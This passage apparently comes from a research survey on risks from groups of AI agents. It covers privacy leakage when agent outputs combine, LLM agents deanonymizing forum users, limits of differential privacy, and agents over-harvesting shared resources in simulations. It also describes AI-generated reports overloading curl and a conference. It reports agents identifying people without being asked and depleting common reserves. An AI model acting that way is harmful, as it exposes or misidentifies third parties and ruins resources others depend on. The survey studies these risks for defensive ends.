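The formula gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that leakage doubles with every agent. The same assumptions support a much smaller upper bound. The final output can reveal at most ε about the last agent's own secret. Anything it reveals about earlier secrets must have come through the previous agent's output, so it can't reveal more about them than that output did. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent adds at most ε per agent, which gives a bound of 5ε for five agents.

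When the secrets are unrelated, limiting what each agent leaks also limits the total, but the total can be higher than any single agent's limit. Five agents that may each reveal one private detail can produce a report containing five. Someone who tested each agent against ε would approve a system that can leak five times as much.

Limits on what each answer reveals can fail altogether when the answers concern the same secret. An outsider learns almost nothing about Priya's salary from the total for twelve salespeople including her, and even less from the total for the other eleven. Both totals would pass a very strict limit, yet subtracting one from the other gives her exact salary. Most compositional leakage is of this kind, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that each agent's secret is independent of the others.

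Asif and Amiri also ran chains of two to five small open models on medical and financial questions. In one set of medical tests, average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This suggests that longer chains leak more, but it doesn't test the theorem, because those agents had no limits. Training the agents to reveal less typically cut leakage by 75 to 90%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

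### Working out who someone is

People who post under a pseudonym rely on it being a lot of work to identify them. One comment might mention a town, another a former employer and a third an unusual hobby. Each detail fits thousands of people, but perhaps only one person fits all three. Until recently, someone had to spend hours finding out who that was.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI agents reduce that work. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in almost all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

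In a larger test, the system searched about 89,000 accounts for those of 987 known people. The researchers set it to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, and it still found 45% of the accounts. An older method, which relied on structured data such as lists of employers and cities, found 0.1%.

The system matched far more people when they had shared more details. In a test on film discussions, the researchers split each person's posts into two sets and asked the system to match them. At a setting where 90% of its answers were right, it matched 3% of people who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. No single mention of a film identifies anyone, so someone who considers each post separately has no obvious point at which to stop posting.

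These accounts were easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to their professional profile aren't trying hard to hide, so they may write more openly. Lermen and colleagues accept that their method may succeed less often on ordinary accounts, but they see no reason to expect more wrong guesses there.

Even if they are right about that, the share of wrong names could be much larger in practice. In the first test, every target had a profile to find, and the agent named the wrong person in about 7% of searches. If only one in ten targets had a profile to find and the other rates stayed the same, searches for 1,000 people would produce about 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. The people wrongly named would suffer an inference harm from posts they never wrote.

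In these tests, the researchers asked the agents to identify people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tested agents without asking them to identify anyone. They gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They then asked an ordinary analytical question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Agents needed both tables to answer it, but they didn't need to say who anyone was.

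Claude 4.5 nevertheless matched the anonymous record to the right person in 77% of these cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. A filter that inspected the request would have found only a question about spending. When the user explicitly asked for a match, without naming anyone, the rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5, 48% for o4-mini and 85% for GPT-5.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's identification rate on the ordinary requests from 77% to 7%. The share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%, so most of the identification had been unnecessary. When the user asked about a particular customer, as someone investigating fraud might, the instruction led Claude to make almost no matches, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's share fell only from 87% to 82%, so the effect on task completion depends heavily on the model.

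Each table had only ten rows and there was always a match to find, so these percentages don't show how often agents identify people in real work. Ko and colleagues also tried 30 real ChatGPT conversations with names and other direct identifiers masked. An agent with web access identified one person out of at most twelve possible users. That rate is low, but it shows that removing names from a conversation doesn't reliably make it anonymous.

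### What a perfect privacy budget leaves open

Suppose researchers study smoking under differential privacy with a very small ε and publish the finding that smokers are much more likely to get cancer. Tom smokes but wasn't in the study. His insurer reads the finding and raises his premium. As in Kasy's example of employers and future parents, differential privacy worked as designed, but the combined data still led to harm, in this case to someone outside the study.

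Differential privacy allows this by design. Its purpose, as Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) point out in *Attribute Privacy*, is to let researchers learn about a population while protecting the individuals in the data. Its defenders can reasonably say that nobody has breached Tom's privacy, and that a rule against such findings would end medical research. The finding may save his life if it persuades him to stop smoking.

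That defence is weaker when the finding concerns a particular set of people. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a science-fiction book club whose members turn out to have an unusually high rate of cancer. The finding reveals that these people are more likely to be ill, but nothing about the causes of cancer, because science fiction doesn't cause it. Advertisers can create a similar situation by aiming a campaign at their own mailing list and studying how the people on it respond.

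Differential privacy also protects groups in principle, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Changing the records of *k* people can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to e^(*k*ε). For a group of 100 at ε = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, the same as for 100 answers about one person. To protect a large group strongly, the system would have to add so much noise that little useful information remained.

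*Distribution privacy* protects facts about a population directly. It is defined like differential privacy, except that it compares two possible populations instead of two files that differ in one record. Chen and Ohrimenko give the example of a government that wants to publish census statistics without revealing what share of people have low incomes. The published figures would have to be almost equally likely whether the true share was, say, 20% or 25%. In their experiments, methods built on this definition made such facts harder to infer and kept the data much more useful than group protection under differential privacy did.

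Zhang and colleagues distinguish between hiding a fact about an organisation's own data and hiding a fact about the wider population. A hospital may not mind people knowing how common a disease is in general but may want to conceal how many of its own patients have it, while a company may want to hide the make-up of its target market. Someone has to decide which kind of fact is secret, and an expert has to describe the populations that outsiders should be unable to tell apart. That is difficult for a group that nobody knew existed until an algorithm assembled it. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) adds that this type of protection may need a lot of noise.

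A more basic problem is that distribution privacy could protect Tom only by hiding how likely smokers are to get cancer, which is what the researchers set out to discover. Few people would want to hide that, although societies do sometimes prefer not to know certain facts. Chen and Ohrimenko note that Lebanon has held no national census since 1932 because the balance between its religious groups is so sensitive.

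Hogan and colleagues similarly prove that any advertising system useful enough for advertisers must reveal something new about the people who see the advertisements. Suppose a company that sells meal kits shows an audience two advertisements, one with a toddler and one without. If the first sells more, the audience probably includes many parents. The company can use that result to design its next campaign and learn more. In this case of non-compositionality, the system that chooses who sees each advertisement and the system that reports sales may each satisfy a reasonable privacy standard, but together they let the company study its audience.

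Bun and colleagues propose *demographic coherence*, which addresses a narrower problem. They split a dataset at random into two halves and let an organisation publish a report based on only one of them. Someone then uses the report to build a predictor, for example one that estimates who has a disability. If its predictions for people in the half used for the report differ from those for similar people in the other half, then being in the data has changed what is predicted about them. The test makes this comparison within subgroups as well as overall, so that the average doesn't hide harm to one group. It doesn't measure whether the predictions are true, since an employer may reject someone because of a false one.

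In an example based on real data, a predictor built from records without names was more likely to label people with cognitive disabilities as disabled if their own records were in the release. Demographic coherence detects that harm, but it wouldn't detect Tom's, because the insurer's predictor treats all smokers alike, whether or not they took part in the study. Bun and colleagues prove that every differentially private release satisfies their condition to some degree, so the condition can't rule out harms that differential privacy allows. They offer it as one of several necessary conditions. Its main advantage is that an organisation can test it on actual data and see which people are at risk.

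### An order of checks for a deployment

Whoever deploys a group of agents should first find out who can see their outputs together, since only those people can combine them. In the payroll example, this includes any manager who receives both totals and anyone who can read the system's logs. In the pregnant woman's case, the answer depends on whether one company runs all three assistants and stores their memories together. The check should also cover any shared history that the agents use for protection. Restricting access to these records or deleting them sooner may solve much of the problem before the firm tries anything more complicated.

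The next task is to list the conclusions that would do harm. A list of sensitive data fields isn't enough, since the word "pregnant" appeared in none of the three conversations. The affected groups identified earlier are a good source of candidates. The list of conclusions will be incomplete, and someone should add to it whenever the agents gain access to a new data source.

The firm can then test the agents together. A tester should receive everything that one outsider could obtain, and a correct plan for combining it, then try to reach each conclusion on the list. The firm also has to count how many harmless questions go unanswered, or it may choose a defence that refuses everything. A separate test should give the agents routine work and record how often they identify someone without being asked. The firm will probably have to build these tests itself. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents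 That Know Too Much*, surveyed the field and found no benchmark that follows an agent through all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

The test results should determine the controls. If the leak comes from totals over many people, differential privacy with one privacy budget shared by all the agents fits best. For leaks of particular facts, Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label that follows it as agents copy and combine it, and rules determine where labelled data may go. A pharmacy could let its agents use names and purchases separately but block any output that joins the two from leaving the company. Information-flow control was the only mechanism in the survey that covered both leakage through combination and leakage between sessions. It works between companies only if all of them respect the labels.

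Some harmful conclusions will remain even if every control works, because they concern people like Tom, who aren't in the data. Adding more noise won't help him unless it also hides the finding. Someone with authority over how the organisation uses its results has to decide whether an insurer may have the finding and what the insurer may do with it.

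## Checking whether agents overdraw a shared resource

Many of the resources that AI agents share can run out. Suppose five companies fish the same lake, and each has an agent that decides how long its boats stay out. Every boat has a licence, and every agent keeps to the licensed hours. The total catch can still be too high, and then the lake runs out of fish.

The lake is a *common-pool resource*, meaning that many can use it and each use leaves less of it. Reid and colleagues give examples closer to software, such as shared credit for an online service, or a reservoir that several companies' energy-management agents draw water from.

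Shared resources recover in different ways. The monthly computing allowance from the earlier example returns in full on the first of the month, however fast the agents spent the previous month's. In the lake, heavy fishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed next year. Overspending the allowance disrupts a firm's work for a week, but overfishing can do permanent damage. Anyone checking for overuse should therefore first ask whether current use reduces future supply.

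### Regrowth and open access

The usual model of a living stock is *logistic regrowth*. If a lake holds *S* tonnes of fish and has room for *K*, the fish add

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

tonnes in a season, where *r* is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. A nearly empty lake adds little because few fish are left to breed, and a nearly full one adds little because food is short. With room for 100 tonnes and an *r* of 0.4, a stock of 10 tonnes adds 3.6 tonnes, a stock of 50 adds 10, and a stock of 90 adds only 3.6 again.

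The peak, here 10 tonnes a season, is the *maximum sustainable yield*. It equals *rK*/4 and occurs when the lake holds half the fish it can support. If the boats catch 12 tonnes every season, the lake will eventually run out of fish, however many it starts with. A catch of 9 tonnes a season is safe while the lake holds 50 tonnes, but below about 34 tonnes the fish can no longer replace what the boats take. A licensed catch that was safe for years can therefore wipe out the fish after one bad season, even if nobody fishes more than before.

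Under *open access*, a shared resource has no owner and no limit on total use. The economist H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that new boats keep entering an open-access fishery as long as there is any profit to be made, until the whole fleet earns no more than it costs to run.

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* made the problem famous. A herdsman on a shared pasture gets the full benefit of each extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can sustain shared resources by monitoring use, punishing violations with graduated penalties, and making rules at several levels, as recounted in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Hardin's account fits best where users have no way to agree on rules or enforce them. AI assistants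 working for strangers are often in that position, because they may not know who else is using the resource, let alone be able to bargain with them.

### How many heavy users a resource can survive

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a resource game simple enough to work out by hand. In each round, a heavy user takes an equal share of the stock, and a restrained user takes half that much. The stock runs out if everyone is a heavy user, but if everyone is restrained, half of it remains and grows back to full capacity by the next round.

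Let *c* be the share of users who show restraint and *s* the stock as a fraction of capacity. After the harvest, *cs*/2 remains. This remainder regrows logistically with an *r* of 2, so next round's stock is

1.5*cs* − 0.5(*cs*)².

The table follows the stock from a full start, as a percentage of capacity.

| Share showing restraint | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | In the long run |
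|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 88 | 81 | 76 | 73 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 62.5 | 42 | 29 | 21 | 0 |

When the stock is low, the squared term is tiny, so next round's stock is about 1.5*c* times this round's. The resource survives only if 1.5*c* is greater than 1, which means more than two thirds of users must show restraint. Above that threshold, the stock settles at (3*c* − 2)/*c*² of capacity.

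The formula also shows when a company gains from heavy use. Suppose only one of the five fishing companies is heavy, so that *c* is 0.8. In the long run, that company takes 12.5% of the lake's capacity each round, compared with 10% if all five showed restraint. The other four get 6.25% each. With four companies, one heavy user drives the stock down to 44% of capacity. It then takes only 11.1% of capacity each round, less than the 12.5% it would get if all four showed restraint. A company that cares about the distant future would therefore show restraint in the group of four but not in the group of five.

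In a group of 64 agents, one heavy user lowers the stock by less than 2% and nearly doubles its own harvest. Caring about future harvests gives it no reason to hold back, because almost all of the harm falls on the other 63.

### When users copy whoever earns more

In the experiment, users could change their behaviour. Willis and colleagues asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. They told the models to put either the group or themselves first. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, so the researchers could run hundreds of agents without calling a model at every move. The code could react to how many others had shown restraint in the previous round, but not to who they were.

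The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two instructions. After playing in groups, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and sometimes switched to that user's model and instruction. The chance of switching was 50% if both had earned the same and rose to at most 73% if the other had earned far more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

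Besides the resource game, the users played a public goods game and a collective-risk game. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and everyone shares the total equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit only if at least half the group contributes. Welfare in the table is 0% for the lowest total the group could earn and 100% for the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with the group-first instruction, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
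|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the resource game, a group that takes everything at once harvests one full stock and then nothing. The best possible group limits its harvest until the last round and then takes everything, which yields the equivalent of 10.5 full stocks over 20 rounds. Scores run from 0% for the first result to 100% for the second, so 91% means about 9.6 stocks and 15% means about 2.4.

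Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance. If half of all users are restrained, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of restrained users. Such a group can earn so much that others copy its members. A group of 64 restrained users would practically never form by chance, so heavy users in groups of that size nearly always have restrained users to exploit. A second reason is that a heavy user in a small group suffers much more of the damage in the long run.

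The instruction to put the group first did not always protect the resource. When all 64 agents used Gemini's group-first strategies, they reached only about half of the possible welfare, although the same model did well in groups of four. Claude's and GPT's group-first strategies did well at every group size tested. The researchers also described each attitude with four synonyms. In the resource game, with all three models, "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those produced by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A developer who tells agents to act collectively should therefore check how they behave.

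The result depends on users finding out how well others are doing and copying them. Real users may stay with a familiar brand, or may never learn that a neighbour's assistant gets more out of a shared service. Willis and colleagues therefore say that copying pushes a population towards the low-welfare outcomes, but they don't predict how fast a real population would get there. The numbers changed with how strongly earnings influenced copying, but the risk remained greater in large groups.

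Reid and colleagues describe the same pressure between companies. If one company's agents limit their use of a shared resource and another's don't, the second company's agents quickly take more of it. A developer who trains agents to hold back may lose customers without saving the resource.

### Draining a reserve that everyone needs

Heavy users in a large group do well at others' expense, but in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, published in July 2026, agents did badly even by their own standard. Four copies of one model each managed electricity for a household with its own generation and a battery. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare during the day and needed 10 at night, which left it 2.75 short. The four could cover their combined shortfall of 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 and regrew logistically. When the reserve couldn't meet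 their requests, they had to use the public grid.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied throughout the simulation. The prompt also included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to conserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The researchers changed only the speed of regrowth. When regrowth peaked at 13.75 or exactly 11 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models tested kept the reserve at or very close to the half-full level at which regrowth is greatest. When the peak fell to 10, every model began to run the reserve down. At a peak of 9.17, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

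With peak regrowth at 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, the group could have avoided this by saving about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a round, or less than half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 each household used at night. The agents could switch off some of their demand, but their requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak regrowth. They later had to take electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the simulation.

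To find out whether self-interest explained the collapse, the researchers calculated what ideal users would have done, first with a planner choosing a policy for all four households and then with each household looking after only itself. Both calculations included a discount factor, which sets how much a user cares about later rounds. At 0.95, service ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as service now, and at 0.90 it counts about 35% as much.

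With a factor of 0.95, even the self-interested households sustained the reserve in every condition, but with 0.90 they ran it down about as far as the real agents had. The agents therefore behaved like self-interested users who were too impatient to sustain the reserve.

In Hardin's tragedy of the commons, each herdsman gains by adding an animal, whatever the others do, and would regret it only as a member of the group. The four households, by contrast, each had a selfish reason to hold back, because they would soon need the reserve again. By meeting all of tonight's demand, they failed to keep the supply going, which was the task in their instructions.

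"Shortsighted" describes how the reserve fell, but the cause is unclear. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or had reason to distrust one another. An agent that expects the other three to empty the reserve gains little by leaving its own share there. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim to separate these explanations. When they let the models reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did not improve. Poor planning may therefore be much of the problem for Gemini but not for GPT or Grok.

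The calculations cover only households that follow the same policy every round, and a solution counted once a search found no way for a household to gain more than about 5% by changing its policy alone. They also assume that the game never ends, whereas the agents played 24 rounds, though nobody told them how many. The calculations are good evidence that selfish but patient households could have kept the reserve going, but they don't prove that every such group would.

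The two experiments suggest different remedies. Better planning might be enough in a group of four, but in a group of thousands, an agent that planned perfectly for its user would see that holding back makes almost no difference to the supply. It would need another reason to hold back, such as a rule or a price.

The energy experiment also shows where to look for early signs of depletion. At the slowest regrowth rate, the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7 but didn't run out until between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. Until then, the reserve could meet nearly every request, but anyone comparing total requests with peak regrowth, or watching the reserve's level, would have had several rounds to act.

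### From GovSim to group norms

Much of this research builds on *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Its simulation, GovSim, gave five agents a lake with up to 100 tonnes of fish. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to that limit, so the agents could safely catch 50 tonnes a month between them. The agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had caught, and then talked. Two other versions used the same mathematics but replaced the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

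Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and many of the weaker models destroyed it in the first month. Among the four most successful models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by about a fifth more than agents that could. Adding one selfish newcomer to four established agents cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

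The experiments also included a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It gave the most each agent could take without shrinking the resource if everyone took the same amount. Groups given this prompt lasted four months longer on average. The prompt may have helped partly because agents no longer had to calculate the safe limit themselves.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run. This is consistent with the lower survival rates in the original study, which were averages that included the pasture and river versions, where models had done worse. The prompt again made a large difference for GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in the first month without the safe limit in its prompt and lasted all twelve months with it.

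Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished alongside four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one of three runs, because they caught too many fish in the first month, before the agents could talk. In another test, the agents shared a house and had to clear rubbish instead of sharing out fish. The mathematics was the same, but most of the models that had failed at fishing succeeded. A model that passes a test about fish may therefore behave differently when the resource is computing time.

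The problem persists with newer models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar fishery with eight more recent models, and 52.5% of groups completed twelve rounds without any agent starving. The figure rose to 75% when agents could write rules as short programs and vote on them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

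Voting on rules helped much less when the lake could not feed everyone. Only one group in forty avoided starvation with voting, and none did without rules. Agents often proposed removing a member to reduce demand, but usually voted the proposal down. Letting them reason at length or giving the group savings to share out helped more, and either change raised the success rate to 27.5%. Groups with savings succeeded mostly by keeping all five agents fed, whereas every successful group with longer reasoning had removed someone.

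Adopting a rule stated in plain words can also help a group. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, didn't tell their agents how catches would affect the stock or their own earnings over time. The agents had to learn from results, how others fared, and a vote on a shared norm after each round. When the researchers removed both the vote and information about others, groups lasted about 16 of a possible 50 rounds, compared with an average of 21 across all versions. Groups that started out selfish and had only the vote lasted 38 rounds.

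Those selfish groups did better with the vote alone than with both sources. One likely reason is that agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. Heavy use spread the same way among the users in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. Leadership may be another way to steer a group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected a leader to set policy survived longer and had higher welfare than groups with an appointed leader or none.

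Too much restraint can also cause harm. In some of Gupta and colleagues' simulations with a fast-growing stock, groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms caught so little that agents starved. Even GPT-4o, which never endangered the lake in the replication of GovSim, caught only 59% of what it safely could have. GPT-4o would have passed a check that measured only whether the resource survived.

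Models may also show restraint out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put 120 units into a common fund. If the group fell short, the players risked losing whatever they had kept. Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could help nobody. Such models look cooperative, but a system that relies on their habit could fail when circumstances change. One model usually contributed nothing in the last round, and a single copy of it among five reliable contributors made the group miss its target in 19 of 30 games.

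When Huynh and colleagues simulated users copying successful models, a larger population did better than a small one at moderate and high risk. With 30 users, copying favoured a model that always contributed its fair share, while with only six it favoured the one that contributed least. This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' apparently contrary result, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept groups at six players, whereas Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups that shared a resource. Many lakes with six boats each may do well even if one lake with hundreds of boats does not. For a real service, the important number is how many agents draw on the same stock.

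### What the games leave out

Most of these experiments used small or older models because running many agents for many rounds is expensive. The largest models did best in GovSim, so today's strongest models might well avoid the planning mistakes. But better planning wouldn't remove the incentive to overuse a resource shared by thousands, and a more capable agent might notice that incentive sooner.

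The agents in the studies by Willis and colleagues and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could not talk to one another. The GovSim results suggest that conversation would have helped, but they come from five agents who could see one another's catches after every round. A company could give its own agents a channel for conversation. It is less clear how a personal assistant would find all the others using the same service, or why it should believe their promises.

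The households in the energy experiment had no instruction to conserve the reserve. Adding one would be easy, and in GovSim a single sentence in the prompt can make a large difference. But that sentence contained the safe limit, which changes with the number of users, as the clinic's does, and also with the size of the stock. Users who want more from their assistants may also look for assistants without the instruction.

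The games are simple. Willis and colleagues allowed only two levels of use. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to harvest, whereas a real resource may have one user who can take most of it. The agents in the energy experiment and in GovSim also knew how much of the resource was left, but few assistants get this information about the services they use. In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues' *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a competitive game depleted a shared environment less when they received its current level, although the researchers had misled them about whether it could regrow.

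Some of these simplifications make collapse more likely than it would be in practice. The owner of a real reserve would probably notice it falling and limit withdrawals or raise the price, and users might find another supplier. Others make the games too easy, since a real resource may have far more than 64 users and no reliable measure of its stock. An operator therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how likely a particular resource is to fail. For that, the operator needs to know the total demand, how fast the resource can regrow at its current level, and how much demand would rise if many more people started using agents.

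## Checking whether agents overload institutions built for human volumes

The staff of a public office can decide only so many cases in a day. Offices have long relied on the effort of applying to keep the number of applications below that limit.

Suppose a driver thinks a £40 parking fine is unfair but pays it because writing an appeal would take an evening. An agent can write the appeal in a minute, and the driver is entitled to send it. If most drivers do the same, the appeals office receives several times as many cases, but a clerk who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

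Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this effort an implicit filter, because it limited submissions to a number officials could read. Officials could also take it as a sign of sincerity, since a person who spent an evening on an appeal probably believed in it. The filter was crude because it favoured people with free evenings and a good command of the language, regardless of how strong their case was.

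### How delay grows as an office fills up

Suppose the office decides appeals one after another and can handle 100 a day on average. Appeals arrive at random, and some take longer to decide than others. If *λ* appeals arrive a day on average, the standard queueing model gives a mean time from arrival to decision of 1/(100 − *λ*) days.

| Appeals a day | Mean delay | Average number in the office |
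|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/20 of a day | 4 |
| 90 | 1/10 of a day | 9 |
| 95 | 1/5 of a day | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 100 or more | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A rise from 80 to 95 appeals a day is only 19%, but it quadruples the delay. At 80 a day, the staff have a fifth of their time free and can catch up after a busy morning. At 95 they have little spare time, so a busy morning delays cases for much longer. At 110 a day, the backlog grows by ten a day, so after 100 working days a new appeal joins a queue of about 1,000 and waits ten days.

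Most of the delay caused by an extra appeal falls on other people. At 95 appeals a day, one more adds about four days of waiting in total, of which its sender bears only a fifth of a day. At 80 a day, it would add a quarter of a day in total.

Longer appeals can overload an office just as extra ones can. If appeals written by agents take 10% longer to read, the office can decide only about 91 a day, so its backlog will keep growing if 95 arrive each day. An office that tracks only the number of appeals could miss this, so it should also track how much of its capacity is in use.

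### Security reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have kept an unusually detailed public record of such an overload. In September 2025 they were receiving three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's lead developer. A team of seven assessed the reports.

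Many reports in 2025 were junk, in which a language model described crashes that had never happened. Because of the junk, the project stopped paying rewards for real flaws on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as in 2024. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In October, Stenberg described getting about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the several days after it.

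That was a burst, and the average is lower. But if each report took one person a day and all seven did nothing else, they could clear only seven a day. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the work at hours to days per report, with better reports taking longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to investigate a plausible one. More accurate models have therefore increased both the work per report and the number of reports worth reading.

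*ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) argues against the advice, often given to curl's maintainers, to ignore anything written with AI, because the reports are typically accurate and ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed to it. The project can't refuse reports of minor flaws either. Software projects list their flaws in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl declines to list a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. In this respect a volunteer project is much like a court, which has to deal with every claim.

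Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a report was worth sending. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes AI models trying strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use until something unexpected happens. Fixing a flaw found this way may protect nobody, even if the report is accurate.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a batch of reports from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software for flaws. On 5 November, the service emailed curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. They confirmed five, classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs with no security risk, and rejected four. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described such bugs. The project had signed up for the scan, but Stenberg thinks other people with similar tools would probably have found and reported the same flaws.

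Stenberg says every one of the hundreds of reports in the months before late October involved AI to some extent, judging mainly by their wording and length. That shows how people wrote the reports, but not how much of the rise AI caused, because some of them might have reported the same flaw anyway. The rise in reports after the project stopped paying for them is better evidence, because it suggests that reports had become much easier to produce. Publicity also adds reports, because each time curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. Most of these researchers still send their reports themselves, so OSS-Scanner's automated email is closer to what agents might do on their own.

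Developers from more than two dozen projects besides curl, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same trend. They were answering an informal poll on social media, so their replies don't show how common the problem is.

The maintainers needed a rest, so they accepted no security reports in July, as *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced. Since 26 October they have handled flaws of low or medium severity in public, hoping that more people will help. Attackers can read those discussions too, so the overload now also affects curl's users, who are slightly less protected while a fix is being prepared.

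### Conference papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules in place, the public list STOC posted after the 2 November deadline contains 1,665 papers. The programme committee has 99 members. If it was the same size in earlier years, the load rose from about eight papers per member to about 17.

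The committee's explanation is that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Its new rules limit each author to five papers and require every submission to be published with its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. This restores some of the effort that AI removed, mainly for the authors the committee is worried about. An author who understands the paper can record the video in an afternoon, but one who doesn't will find it much harder.

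The committee expects many more mediocre papers, but there will be no acceptance rate to test that against until it announces its decisions in February 2027. Some of the extra papers may be good. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences.

Submissions to STOC were flat before 2027, which makes it easier to attribute the jump to something new. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. It was already growing by two thirds a year, so AI tools can't account for all of its latest rise. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year, which suggests that authors didn't simply move to STOC from its competitors.

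### Courts, consultations, job applications and websites

Official figures exist for some courts, such as the German social courts that blame AI for most of the recent rise in their caseload. But a count of filings can't show how many of the new claims had merit, and an AI-written claim may come from someone who would have sued anyway.

For public consultations, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely on an older example. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. Those activists were organised and didn't need AI, so the case shows how fragile such offices already were, but not how much agents would add to the load.

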